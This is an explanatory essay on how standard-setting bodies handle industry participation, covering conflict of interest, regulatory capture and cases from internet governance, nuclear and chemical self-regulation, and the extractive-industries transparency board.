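# When standard-setting bodies should exclude or limit the industries they govern

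## What an industry seat is and how rules can limit it

A standard-setting body is an organisation that writes rules or specifications for others to follow, whether or not they are legally binding. These bodies decide how a sprinkler system should work, how a company should report its profits and, more recently, how a developer should test an AI system. The companies that will have to follow the rules have much of the expertise needed to write them, so many bodies give these companies a seat, which is a formal place that lets its holder draft, vote on or block a standard. Others cap the industry's share of the votes, restrict what its people may do in meetings, or exclude them altogether.

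### How a voluntary text gains force

According to the Penn Program on Regulation's *A Primer on Voluntary Codes and Standards* (2022), there are thousands of standard-setting organisations worldwide, including the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the National Fire Protection Association. In the United States they are private. Committees of industry representatives, academics, other interested people and sometimes officials deliberate over the text of the standards, which are voluntary.

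In practice, these standards still gain legal force. A court hearing a product-liability case may take a standard as the measure of reasonable care. Two firms may write it into a contract to define what counts as doing the job. A regulator may incorporate it by reference, which means citing the private text in a regulation so that it becomes mandatory. US federal and state agencies have done this with tens of thousands of provisions. Government purchasing contracts can also make a standard binding. The model clause in FindLaw's *Technical Industry Standards* (2018), which uses ground beef as its example, has a blank for the name of an outside organisation and its specification, and the contractor must conform to whatever the purchasing officer writes there.

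Circular A-119 (OMB, 2020), issued by the White House budget office, requires federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards instead of their own, in both regulation and procurement, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. An agency that writes its own standard instead must file a report explaining why. To qualify, the outside body needs an open process, due process, an appeals procedure, consensus (general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity) and balance, which OMB describes as "no single interest dominating the decision-making". Industry may therefore sit on these bodies, and OMB does not specify how many seats would amount to domination.

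As the European Ombudsman explains, EU product laws have set out only essential requirements since 1985, and the European Commission asks one or more of three recognised standards organisations (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) to supply the detail in a harmonised standard. If the Commission approves the standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, a manufacturer who follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that the authorities treat the product as complying with the law. The EU AI Act's *Article 40* extends this presumption to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk and to general-purpose AI models, so far as the cited standards cover the Act's requirements. A company that helps to draft a harmonised standard therefore helps to decide what counts as complying with the law.

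### Conflict of interest, bias, corruption and capture

A conflict of interest exists when a secondary interest, such as pay or shares, could sway a person's judgement on a duty they owe, whether or not it does. This definition follows the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, which a US committee wrote with medicine in mind. Ambition and loyalty to friends or students are also secondary interests. Policies focus on money because it is easier to count and to regulate fairly, and the committee did not assume that money necessarily corrupts more than other interests.

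A conflict-of-interest rule based on a person's circumstances doesn't require anyone to judge that person's motives or decisions. People told they have a conflict tend to reply that they would never let money influence them, or that others should judge them by their decisions. The National Academies answer that outsiders can seldom establish a motive, and that most people affected by a decision cannot assess its quality, or can do so only after the damage has happened.

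Conflicts also vary in severity, depending on how likely the interest is to sway the person and how much harm would follow if it did. The likelihood depends on the interest's value, the length and closeness of the relationship, and how much discretion the person has. Shares in a small biotechnology firm awaiting a trial result are a more serious conflict than an occasional speaking fee. The committee gave medical practice guidelines as an example of wide consequences, since they can affect millions of patients, and many technical standards have equally wide consequences.

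Bias is a tendency to favour one side when judging. A scientist with no outside income may be biased towards a favourite theory, and a shareholder may judge fairly. Corruption is the abuse of office for private gain. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, distinguishes corruption from conflict of interest in its guidelines for public officials (OECD 2003). In its view, once a private interest has in fact compromised an official's work, the case is better regarded as misconduct, abuse of office or even corruption. The OECD has a separate category for conflicts that are only apparent, but the National Academies would stop contrasting "perceived" and "actual" conflicts, because the contrast encourages people to treat a conflict as unreal until somebody proves that it distorted someone's judgement.

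Capture occurs when a rule-making body steadily shifts away from the public interest and towards the interest of the industry it governs. The term applies to the body, not to individual members. Capture can happen without bribery, and a body full of members with conflicts of interest may still avoid it.

In the classic account, *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" there. Stigler listed what an industry might want from the state's power to coerce: subsidies, barriers against new competitors, handicaps for substitute products, and fixed prices. His example of a barrier was the Civil Aeronautics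 Board, which had not let a single new trunk airline start up since its creation in 1938. Producers can win such benefits because a compact group organises more easily than a mass of scattered, ill-informed consumers, an idea ProMarket (2021) traces to the economist Mancur Olson. The producers pay for lobbying, campaigns and jobs for former politicians, and the consumers mostly do not notice.

Stigler also held that researchers should infer the purpose of a regulation from its effects. If an industry gained, the industry had probably wanted the rule. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, regard this as far too easy. Every regulation moves money around, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. On their view a claim of capture has to show three things:

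1. an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could refute;
2. a shift of policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
3. action by the industry, taken with that aim, and effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

The public interest is the most awkward of these. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests the aims that legislators wrote into statute as one possible yardstick. That works less well for a private standards committee with no statute behind it, though a harmonised standard can be compared with a law.

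Carpenter and Moss concede that their test for intent may miss real cases, but they accept this because they think over-diagnosis is currently far more common. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter call the field's weak evidence a long-standing open secret. The test may be somewhat easier to meet for standards bodies than for government agencies, at least where the bodies keep drafts, comments and votes that show which company asked for which change.

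Carpenter and Moss draw two further distinctions that matter for the choice of remedy. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces a regulation's benefit, but the public is still better off with the regulation than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or a wholly new one. The second distinction concerns the kind of rules firms seek. Stigler worried about firms acquiring rules that shut out competitors, while Carpenter and Moss describe "corrosive" capture, in which firms make rules or their enforcement less strict than the law or the public interest calls for. Most worries about AI companies on standards committees concern corrosive capture, but the older worry survives in debates on technology. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, expects firms such as Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to restrain them, and counts this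 among the reasons to leave AI mostly to general-purpose law. Carpenter and Moss would call that conclusion premature, since weak capture is a reason to repair a rule-making process before abandoning it.

### Degrees of participation

Between full membership and a closed door lie several arrangements, here in rough order from most say to least.

1. Companies draft and vote like any other member. Where the body works by consensus, in the sense of a decision without sustained objection from an important interest, a single seat can amount to a veto.
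2. Companies draft and vote, but under a balance cap, a limit on the share of seats or votes that one interest group may hold. A cap prevents the industry from outvoting everyone else. It does little about a veto.
3. Companies attend as observers. An observer may speak and submit text but has no vote and cannot block.
4. People from the industry may serve only after severing their ties: they end their employment, and usually their shareholding, before they take the seat.
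5. Companies answer written consultations and never enter the room. They see a draft once others have framed the questions.
6. The body excludes the industry and, in the strictest versions, keeps its contacts with companies to a minimum.

A rule that requires members to cut their ties to industry is hard to place in this order. A former company engineer who has sold her shares has a full vote, which no observer has, but her old employer can no longer instruct or reward her. The body can therefore use her knowledge without giving the company control over her. The rule may not change her old habits of thought, however. Carpenter and Moss discuss "cultural capture", in which regulators come to share the industry's assumptions without anybody paying them.

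Formal status can also be a poor guide to influence. An observer who brings the only worked-out draft to a meeting may shape a standard more than a voting member who has not read it. OMB tells agencies to consider whether fees and modes of participation keep out small firms, public interest groups and the general public, because opening seats to these groups does not balance a committee if they cannot afford to fill them.

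### Tools for managing a conflict

Several tools can accompany almost any of these arrangements, and bodies often combine them.

Disclosure means declaring an interest, on appointment and whenever circumstances change. The OECD's guidelines state that a declaration does not in itself resolve a conflict; somebody still has to act on it. The most common next step is recusal, in which the member takes no part in the discussion or vote that the interest affects. Recusal suits occasional conflicts. A company employee on a committee that writes rules for that company would have grounds for recusal on nearly every agenda item, and the OECD recommends a change of duties where a conflict is likely to continue. Divestment means selling the interest. A milder substitute is a blind trust, in which somebody else manages the assets and the owner does not know what the trust holds.

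Cooling-off periods require a person to wait between working for an industry and setting its rules, or between setting the rules and taking a job with a company subject to them. The prospect of such a job can influence someone still in office, and the OECD notes that negotiating one before leaving is widely regarded as a conflict of interest. Independent funding applies to the body rather than its members. A committee whose members own no shares in the industry may still hesitate to offend the companies that fund it. The National Academies make the related point that, in medical education, long-term company funding has more potential for influence than a one-off grant.

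The OECD warns that overly tight controls can deter people from seeking office. Rules may also achieve little in practice. OECD (2026) puts the worldwide gap between conflict-of-interest regulations and practice at 43 percentage points.

### Who counts as industry

All of these rules work only if someone can tell who belongs to the industry. Suppose a committee of ten is writing a fire-safety standard for home batteries, and its rules allow battery makers two seats. The other eight members include a consultant whose largest client makes batteries, an officer of the installers' trade association, a professor whose laboratory depends on a manufacturer's grant, and a housing company that buys batteries in bulk and wants them cheap. They also include a maker of diesel generators, which would benefit from a standard so strict that nobody could sell a battery. The industry officially has two of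 the ten votes, but on a question of cost it may have six, because the consultant, the officer, the professor and the housing company may side with the battery makers. The generator maker also has money at stake, but it will vote the other way.

The transport industry had no single interest to represent in the early 1930s, when US railways used state regulation to fight the new trucking business. Stigler found that Texas and Louisiana set a payload limit of 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with trains, but 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. Across the states, weight limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks and where railways ran longer hauls, on which trucks threatened them less.

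Funded academics are probably the hardest case for AI. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) examines an article by seventeen authors that calls for AI policy to meet a high standard of evidence. Five of the seventeen had for-profit industry affiliations that the article did not disclose, among them a vice president of AI research at Meta and co-founders of companies such as Databricks and Together.ai. The authors later added a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations, without naming any. This does not show that their argument was wrong or insincere, but a committee that filled its academic seats from the author list, going by university addresses, would have seated company founders without knowing it. *Pitfalls* also cites earlier work finding that a large majority of the computer science faculty it examined had at some point worked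 for big technology companies or taken their money, so a rule that disqualified all of them would leave few candidates.

### Why counting seats does not measure strictness

Stringency is how much a standard demands beyond what companies already do, and how far anyone can check compliance. If every developer already tests its product for a hundred hours, requiring a hundred hours of testing adds no stringency. A requirement of "appropriate testing" adds almost none, because no inspector could show that a company had broken it. OMB lists similar factors for agencies to weigh when choosing a standard, including the level of protection it provides, the clarity of its wording and the agency's ability to enforce it.

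The number of industry seats is a poor guide to how much industry influences a standard. When a committee decides by consensus, one determined objector can weaken a text as much as ten can. A standard may also be vague because nobody yet knows how to measure what it covers. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) lists immature evaluation methods among the problems specific to AI, and removing every company from the committee would not solve that problem.

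Companies also do not always want weak rules. The Conversable Economist (2022), a blog on economics, relays a point from Stigler's colleague Sam Peltzman that large established firms bear the cost of proving a drug safe and effective far more easily than small innovators do, and that the US banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to exit. An incumbent with a seat might therefore push for a demanding standard, which might give the public more safety but less competition. Carpenter and Moss describe how large textile firms stopped trying to change US limits on workplace cotton dust once they had paid to comply. An economist took this as a sign that the firms valued the barrier to newcomers, but Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia or public support for the rule would explain it equally well. To learn whether seats weaken standards, one has to compare the texts with existing practice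 and with what the drafters might otherwise have written.

### Five positions

Supporters of open participation, the custom in internet governance, would let companies join on the same terms as everyone else and rely on expertise, transparency and argument. Supporters of balanced seats would let companies help make decisions as long as no group can outvote the others, as on the boards that oversee transparency in oil, gas and mining. A third camp would give the industry a voice but no vote, as in international food standards, so that governments hear what companies know and then decide without them. Supporters of severed ties want people with industry experience but no continuing stake, which is the rule for full-time members of the main accounting boards. Supporters of exclusion, whose model is tobacco control, believe some industries' interests conflict so deeply with a body's purpose that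 those industries should have no part in writing its rules.

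## The case for open industry participation: internet governance and industry self-regulation

The case for letting companies take part freely, or even lead, begins with their knowledge. The people who run a network, a reactor or a domain registry know which requirements would break it, and much of that knowledge isn't in journals or regulators' files. Engineers reveal more of it when arguing over a draft line by line than their companies would in a formal submission, and engineers from rival firms can catch errors and self-serving claims in each other's proposals. This is a real advantage over written consultation, but a body can hear companies this way without giving them a vote or a veto. Rivals also have little reason to correct each other when the same omission would save all of them money.

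Companies must also implement a voluntary standard for it to have any effect, and they are more likely to adopt one they helped write, partly because they will have removed anything they could not build. This argument for participation is strongest where the standards body cannot compel compliance, and weaker where the law backs the standard. A manufacturer that wants the EU's presumption of conformity, for example, has good reason to follow a harmonised standard whether or not it liked the drafting. A committee can also win adoption by requiring very little, so wide adoption is poor evidence that a standard is demanding.

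Industry can move faster than governments, too. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979, US utilities set up their own safety institute by December. But this speed depends on the companies agreeing. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, opened a consultation on one disclosure form in September 2022, and the rule was not settled until September 2025.

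### What trade law requires

The remaining argument comes from trade law. Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a government that regulates a product must base its rules on the relevant international standard, unless that standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim such as safety. In 2000 a WTO committee set out six principles for the bodies that write international standards:

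1. Transparency: the body publishes its work programme, drafts and final texts, and leaves time for written comments.
2. Openness: relevant bodies from at least all WTO members can join without discrimination and take part at every stage.
3. Impartiality and consensus: the process favours no particular supplier, country or region, and tries to reconcile conflicting views.
4. Effectiveness and relevance: standards respond to regulatory and market needs, and where possible specify performance instead of design.
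5. Coherence: bodies avoid duplicating or contradicting each other's work.
6. Development: bodies look for ways to help developing countries take part.

These principles favour openness, but mainly to countries. The "relevant bodies" are typically national standards institutes, and each country decides whom to send. The WTO's Appellate Body applied the openness principle in 2012, in Mexico's complaint about US "dolphin-safe" labels on tuna. It agreed with the US that the rival scheme Mexico relied on was not an international standard, because new countries could join the organisation behind it only by invitation. The six principles do not stop a body from capping company votes or seating companies as observers. The third may even encourage such limits, since a committee that one supplier dominates is hardly impartial.

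### The Internet Engineering Task Force

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the protocols that computers use to exchange data, comes close to fully open participation. Resnick (2014) explains in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* that it has "participants" rather than members because nobody could work out who would be entitled to vote on a given question. People take part as individuals. An employer may pay for an engineer's flights and tell her what to argue for, but it holds no seat.

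Working groups decide by "rough consensus", so a lone objector cannot block a decision. The chair can declare a decision over an objection if the group has truly considered it and concluded either that it has an answer to the objection or that the problem is not serious enough to stop for. Resnick advises chairs to ask "Can anyone not live with choice A?" and then to ask why, which separates people who merely prefer something else from people who have found a defect. In meetings, a chair may ask each side to hum instead of raising hands, as a reminder that nobody is counting votes. An objector who thinks the group has missed a technical error can appeal.

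The number of people on each side is not supposed to decide the outcome. Resnick writes that a hundred people in favour and five against might not amount to rough consensus, while five in favour and a hundred against might. A company should therefore gain nothing by filling the room with its staff. At other standards bodies, firms have packed votes, sometimes with antitrust consequences. Resnick also rules out horse-trading, in which two participants each drop an objection to the other's proposal. They appear to agree, but both problems remain in the standard.

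Much depends on the chair, who usually has an outside employer. Resnick himself worked for the chipmaker Qualcomm when he wrote the document. He also concedes that more and more IETF decisions had become "indistinguishable from voting", with majorities often winning without considering the minority's concerns. The IETF's creed of "rough consensus and running code" also gives weight to what companies have already built. In one of Resnick's examples, a group chooses the clumsier of two protocols because its participants already have much similar code. That may well be good engineering, but the companies with the most deployed software can make this argument more often than anyone else.

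The IETF limits employer representation in one place, the committee that chooses its leaders. Under the IETF's rules, ten voting volunteers, drawn by lot, select the people who run its technical steering and architecture boards, and no more than two of the ten may share a primary affiliation. The draw must use a method that outsiders can check and nobody can influence. If one company employed 30% of a large pool of volunteers, a lottery without the cap would give it three or more of the ten places about 62% of the time. The cap does not apply to the working groups that draft the standards. Volunteers originally had to have attended three of the last five meetings, a test that favours people whose employers pay for travel. The IETF revised the qualifications in 2023, according to the RFC Editor's index.

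How well this model works in other fields depends on who is harmed by a bad standard. If two companies' routers cannot exchange data, their customers notice and both companies lose business, so most participants want the protocol to work. Those who write a weak safety standard may suffer no consequences for years, and the people it endangers may not take part in writing it.

### ICANN's seats and its board

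At ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, money is more plainly at stake. Registries run top-level domains such as .com, and registrars sell names in them to the public. Both work under contracts with ICANN and must follow its policies, which they also help to write. Policy for generic domains goes through the council of the Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO). Under the bylaws published in ICANN (2018), registries and registrars have three council seats each, commercial and non-commercial users have six each, and a nominating committee fills three more, one of them non-voting.

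That gives the contracted companies only six of the council's twenty votes, but an ordinary motion needs a majority in each of the council's two houses. The registries and registrars hold six of the seven votes in their own house, so they can block almost any motion if they vote together.

ICANN's board makes the final decision on policy. ICANN's *Governance Guidelines* bar national government officials from serving as directors, but people from the industry may serve. The directors whose interests ICANN lists on its website include a senior corporate counsel at Amazon, the chief executive of Canada's domain registry and a vice president of Akamai, which delivers web content for other companies.

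The board manages these ties through recusal. Under ICANN's *Conflicts of Interest Policy* (2012), a director who may have a conflict must disclose it in writing to the general counsel and stop using personal influence on the matter. Governance committee members with no stake in the matter then decide, in the director's absence, whether a conflict exists. If they find one, the director may make a presentation but must then leave while they discuss the conflict. The director may not vote on the matter, and may join the deliberations only on terms that a majority of the disinterested members accept. The committee also reviews every director's interests once a year and considers whether any are so pervasive that the director should no longer serve.

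Recusal becomes awkward when many directors have the same kind of interest. For its programme to introduce new top-level domains, ICANN had to set up a separate committee of board members without conflicts. A review later recommended that the nominating committee choose some directors from outside the usual ICANN circles. The minutes of ICANN's *Meeting of the Governance Committee of the Board (BGC)* (2026) record that members wanted enough independent directors to avoid relying on a special committee again. They also worried that outsiders might take too long to learn the work and that overly strict criteria could exclude qualified people. In March 2026 they asked staff for another paper and left the question open.

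### Whether lawyers may hide their clients

People who join a GNSO working group file a statement of interest naming their employer and anyone they represent. The form used to exempt participants from naming a client if "professional ethical obligations" prevented disclosure, so a lawyer could argue over the rules for new domains on behalf of a company that nobody else in the group could identify. A task force proposed requiring the lawyer to specify the obligation and describe the client in general terms, for instance as a large brand holder in the entertainment sector. The task force could not agree on whether to keep the exemption at all.

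The GNSO Council (2024) later sent the written positions of its member groups to ICANN's committee of governments. The registries wanted to abolish the exemption. They argued that if two lawyers each spoke for an unnamed "large brand holder", nobody could tell whether both had the same client, so one company could stack a working group. They also argued that any company could stay anonymous by hiring a lawyer. They added that US law does not generally treat a client's identity as privileged, and that a client who wants to take part can consent to being named. The non-commercial users agreed and described disclosure as a protection against capture.

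Business users and intellectual-property lawyers wanted to keep the exemption. The business group gave the example of a lawyer whose client plans to apply for a new domain. Naming the client could prompt a rival to file a competing application, and the business group thought that telling only the working group's chair would not help because information leaks from ICANN. The intellectual-property group argued that abolishing the exemption would force lawyers to break their professional rules or stay away, which would amount to discrimination under ICANN's bylaws. The business group also urged scepticism about the registries' sudden interest in transparency. Registries might want to know who is planning to compete with them, but that does not answer their point about stacked groups.

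In September 2023, according to the minutes of the GNSO Council (2023), the chair of the responsible committee withdrew the whole package of reforms. The registries and registrars had told her they would vote it down because it restated the exemption. The regulated companies used their blocking power to seek more disclosure, which a simple theory of capture would not predict. A business representative pointed out that people rarely used the statements, which relied on an honour system nobody enforced.

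The question then moved to the board. Murphy (2025), in *ICANN slaps open-mic ban on conflicted lawyers*, reports that the board's new code followed advice from the governments' committee and took about a year and a half to develop. Some commenters on the 2024 draft called it unworkable and unenforceable, according to ICANN's summary. The following summer, the ICANN Business Constituency's *Comment on Updated ICANN Community Participant Code of Conduct Concerning SOIs* (2025) repeated the argument that forced disclosure could exclude valuable legal expertise.

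ICANN (2025) sided with the supporters of disclosure. Its code, adopted on 14 September 2025, bars participants who cannot disclose an interest from taking part on that issue. A lawyer with a secret client may read the public mailing lists and watch open meetings, but has to name the client before commenting or joining a group. Consultants must name the clients they work for within ICANN, researchers must name their funders, and trade associations must make available a list of the entities they represent, with information on their funding. A company with a confidential patent application that a policy could affect must either reveal the claim or keep its representatives out of the discussion.

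The code does not ask anyone to step aside because of an interest they have declared. ICANN takes the view that in most situations, once participants have properly disclosed their interests, "conflict of interest concerns are not present". The OECD, by contrast, holds that declaring a conflict does not in itself resolve it. Under ICANN's rules, a director with a conflict has to leave the room, while a registry's employee in a working group can declare their employer and continue arguing. ICANN can defend this difference by saying that working groups exist to bring interests together and the board exists to judge the result, but that defence depends on having enough directors without conflicts.

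Group chairs are mainly responsible for enforcement and can warn people or remove them temporarily. The most serious penalty is a ban from future participation. ICANN's ombuds has no specific power to investigate breaches of the code. Eight months after adoption, the board asked participants whether the code was working, and the transcript of ICANN's *Board Engagement with the Community* (2026) suggests that the code had led to more reminders than new disclosures. The council for country-code domains had made updates a regular agenda item, and its representative, Alejandra Reynoso, rated the effect "medium". Others complained about separate forms for every group and about statements that nobody updated. Claire Craig, speaking for the committee that represents individual users, said chairs should not have to act as investigators, and asked what happens when the chair's own affiliation is in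 question.

Avri Doria, a consultant, said that consultants are always looking for work and may be tempted to please a company that is interviewing them, but can seldom reveal whom they are talking to. Greg DiBiase, the Amazon lawyer on the board, thought the code covered only those a participant already represents, not prospective clients, and promised to take the question back.

### Industry-run safety rules in nuclear power and chemicals

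Neither internet body exists mainly to prevent accidents. Two American industries did set up their own safety programmes after disasters, with quite different results.

Nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after Three Mile Island. The political scientist Joseph Rees studied it in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), using interviews and internal documents. Every US utility with a nuclear plant joined. INPO writes standards for running a plant and sends teams, which include staff from other utilities, to spend about two weeks on site checking the plant's practices against those standards. It then grades the plant. In the period Rees describes, INPO's president showed each company's grades to a private meeting of the industry's chief executives, and few wanted to be at the bottom. The industry's mutual insurer also considered the grades when setting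 premiums.

Emergency shutdowns, a rough measure of how smoothly plants run, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. INPO can't be credited with the whole decline, because the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its own requirements over the same years. Every utility belonged to INPO, so there were also no non-members to compare. Rees's evidence is stronger on how the pressure worked than on how much of the improvement it caused.

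His most telling case is the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where peer pressure worked only after the federal regulator had closed the plant. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without much effect. In 1987 the regulator learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and shut the plant down. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the owner's board, and the company's top executives left.

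The chemical industry created its Responsible Care programme after the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands of people. The US trade association adopted it in 1988 and required every member to commit to its principles and codes of practice. In the programme's first decade, companies largely assessed their own compliance, and the association did not require outside inspections or expel firms for falling short.

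King and Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed about 3,600 plants belonging to some 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic releases that plants must report to the federal government. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. Firms that joined tended to pollute more than their peers to begin with. Emissions fell over the decade for both members and non-members, but members improved more slowly relative to their industries. King and Lenox suspected that some firms had joined for the programme's reputation without doing the work, since nobody would find out or punish them.

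The obvious explanation for the difference is that INPO had inspectors, grades with consequences and a regulator that could close a plant, while Responsible Care had none of these behind its codes. Rees puts at least as much weight on the utilities' shared exposure, hence his title. Another serious accident could have turned the public against every reactor in the country, and federal law required all reactor owners to contribute if the damages from one plant's accident exceeded its insurance. A chemical plant's routine emissions mostly harmed people nearby rather than other chemical companies.

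Later work on Responsible Care helps to separate these explanations. In two papers from 2013, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger studied plants between 1988 and 2001 and tried to correct for firms choosing whether to join. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16%. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* estimated that it cut the likelihood of accidents by about 69%. Both estimates assume that the characteristics of a firm's other plants influenced a given plant only through the decision to join, which is open to doubt. If they are even roughly right, the same programme, with the same weak enforcement, reduced accidents but not air pollution. Shared exposure would explain the difference, because an explosion damages the whole industry's reputation. AI companies, which now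 have their own safety forums, may have a similar incentive to prevent a spectacular accident and much less reason to police each other over diffuse harms.

INPO's methods also depended on secrecy, which should make supporters of open participation uncomfortable. Plant managers spoke frankly to its inspectors because the reports stayed confidential. When a public-interest group sued for reports that INPO had shared with the federal regulator, an appeals court ruled in 1992 that the regulator could withhold them.

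## The case for balanced seats: extractive transparency boards and voting caps

When a standards body gives a vote to anyone who turns up, whoever can send the most people has the most power. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association was revising its electrical code, which many US state and local governments copy into law. Indian Head, which made plastic conduit for electrical wiring, had proposed that the code allow plastic as well as steel, and an expert panel had approved the proposal. It then needed a simple majority of the members at the annual meeting. Allied Tube, the largest US producer of steel conduit, joined other steel companies in recruiting 230 new members to vote against it. The recruits included employees from divisions that sold no electrical products and the wife of a sales director. Group leaders directed them by walkie-talkie and hand signal, and the proposal lost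 by 394 votes to 390.

The steel companies had technically followed the association's rules. When Indian Head sued under antitrust law, Allied Tube replied that it had in effect been lobbying the governments that adopt the code, and that the law protects such lobbying. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), because the association was a private body and some of its members had a financial reason to shut out a rival product. The Court held that private safety standards can help competition, but only if the body's procedures keep such members from biasing the result.

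An earlier case, *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), involved no vote. Hydrolevel sold a device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low, and its version had a time delay. A vice president of the dominant manufacturer, McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chair of the society's subcommittee on that part of the boiler code. He and his colleagues worked with the subcommittee's chair on a letter asking the society about time delays. The society's staff passed the letter to the same chair, who drafted a reply suggesting that devices with a time delay were unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen showed the reply to customers, and Hydrolevel eventually went out of business. The Court held the society liable for what its volunteers had done in its name, although the society had neither approved their conduct nor gained from it.

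A cap on the steel companies' share of the vote would have stopped Allied Tube, but only recusal could have helped Hydrolevel. In both cases, companies used a standard against a competitor. Antitrust law gives standards bodies less reason to worry about a whole industry agreeing on a weak standard, because then there is no excluded competitor who could sue.

### ANSI's one-third rule

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits US standards developers, sets numerical limits for the balance that OMB leaves undefined. Under the historical criteria in ANSI's *Essential Requirements*, no single interest category may make up more than one-third of the voting body for a safety-related standard. For other standards, no category may hold a majority. The usual categories are producers, users and general interest. A body that exceeds these limits must try to recruit from the missing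 groups, unless ANSI has approved a different formula for it.

The one-third limit matters because ANSI's example of a test for consensus is approval by two-thirds of those voting. On a safety committee of twelve, producers can hold four seats. If all four vote no and everyone else votes yes, the standard passes with exactly two-thirds. If one of the other eight abstains, the standard gets seven votes out of eleven, or 64%, and fails. Producers voting together therefore need only one abstention to block it. The cap's effect also depends on how members are categorized. The housing company on the battery committee would count as a user, though it may vote with the manufacturers.

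### What an opponent at the table adds

Instead of capping industry's votes, a body can strengthen the public's side, as Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed for regulation in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). In their account, a regulator and a company that deal with each other for years both gain from cooperation, since the company fixes problems without a fight and the regulator does not prosecute trivial faults. But the same closeness makes it easy for the regulator to overlook serious ones. Their remedy, tripartism, was to give a public interest group access to all the regulator's information, a seat in the negotiations and the same right to sue as the regulator. A company would then have to win over both the regulator and the group, and if the group became too lenient, a rival group could compete for its place.

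Supporters of balanced seats argue that, during drafting, a company's opponents have a reason to look for flaws in its claim that a requirement is unworkable, and the company has a reason to look for flaws in their estimate of harm. Formal models of advice from opposed experts support part of this argument. Supporters also expect a text that both sides have accepted to last longer, because neither has much reason to attack it afterwards.

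However, tripartism was a theory of enforcement that kept a government regulator in charge. A campaign group on a private board usually has the information and the seat but no right to sue. If it loses an argument, it can complain in public or leave.

### The EITI board

The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) applies the balanced model worldwide. In 2003 governments, companies and campaign groups agreed on its principles for publishing what companies pay for oil, gas and minerals and what governments receive. According to allAfrica's *Liberia* (2026), 56 countries now implement its Standard. The articles of association in EITI (2023) create a board with a chair and 20 other members, whom three constituencies nominate:

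| Constituency | Board seats | Fewest "yes" votes a resolution needs from it |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 9, at most 3 of them for countries that support the Standard without implementing it | 3 |
| Companies and investors | 6, at most 1 of them for financial institutions | 2 |
| Civil society | 5 | 2 |

A resolution put to a vote needs 13 of the 21 votes as well as these minimums. Companies hold 29% of the seats, which would satisfy ANSI's limit for a safety standard. But implementing countries must also publish their figures, and they hold at least six seats. The parties subject to the Standard therefore hold at least 12 of the 21 seats, and civil society holds five.

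Under the voting rule, five of the six companies would have to withhold their votes to block a decision. In practice the board decides by consensus and votes only if the chair calls for it, which gives each member far more power to block a decision than the voting rule does.

Each constituency chooses its nominees in its own way. A members' meeting then elects them, with equal voting weight for each of the three constituencies. Countries choose their nominees by region. allAfrica reported that in October 2026 Zambia and Liberia won the two places for English- and Portuguese-speaking Africa, and Nigeria lost. Companies mostly settle their nominations among themselves. EITI's *Constituency Guidelines for Companies* (2022) record a customary split of three seats for oil and gas, two for mining and one that commodity traders share with financial institutions. Changing the split requires the support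 of 75% of the constituency, and failure to reply counts as a vote against. The mining industry's trade association runs the selection for the mining seats, and by 2022 it had never needed to hold an election.

The board's code of conduct binds board members, alternates (the deputies who stand in for them), staff and the members of national committees. Under EITI (2024), a manual for the board, members should leave the discussion when the board assesses a country where they hold citizenship or their organisation has its headquarters. The manual has no matching rule for company representatives when the board discusses what companies must disclose. They are only expected to alert the board if a discussion of a country's status specifically affects their employer.

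Companies that support the EITI pay an annual fee and agree to meet a list of Expectations, currently nine. Under the third, according to the EITI, they publish their payments to governments project by project, even in countries outside the scheme, or explain why this is "not feasible". A country that falls short of the Standard risks suspension and eventually expulsion, and its representative loses the board seat while it is suspended. If a company falls short of the Expectations, the EITI only encourages it to improve.

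### The complaint against ExxonMobil's representative

The 2010 Dodd-Frank Act required the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to make oil, gas and mining companies disclose their payments to governments. Congress overturned the SEC's rule in 2017. According to the *USEITI grievance letter*, Exxon and Chevron met members of Congress about the measure to overturn it, and the American Petroleum Institute lobbied against the disclosure law while representing industry on the EITI's US committee.

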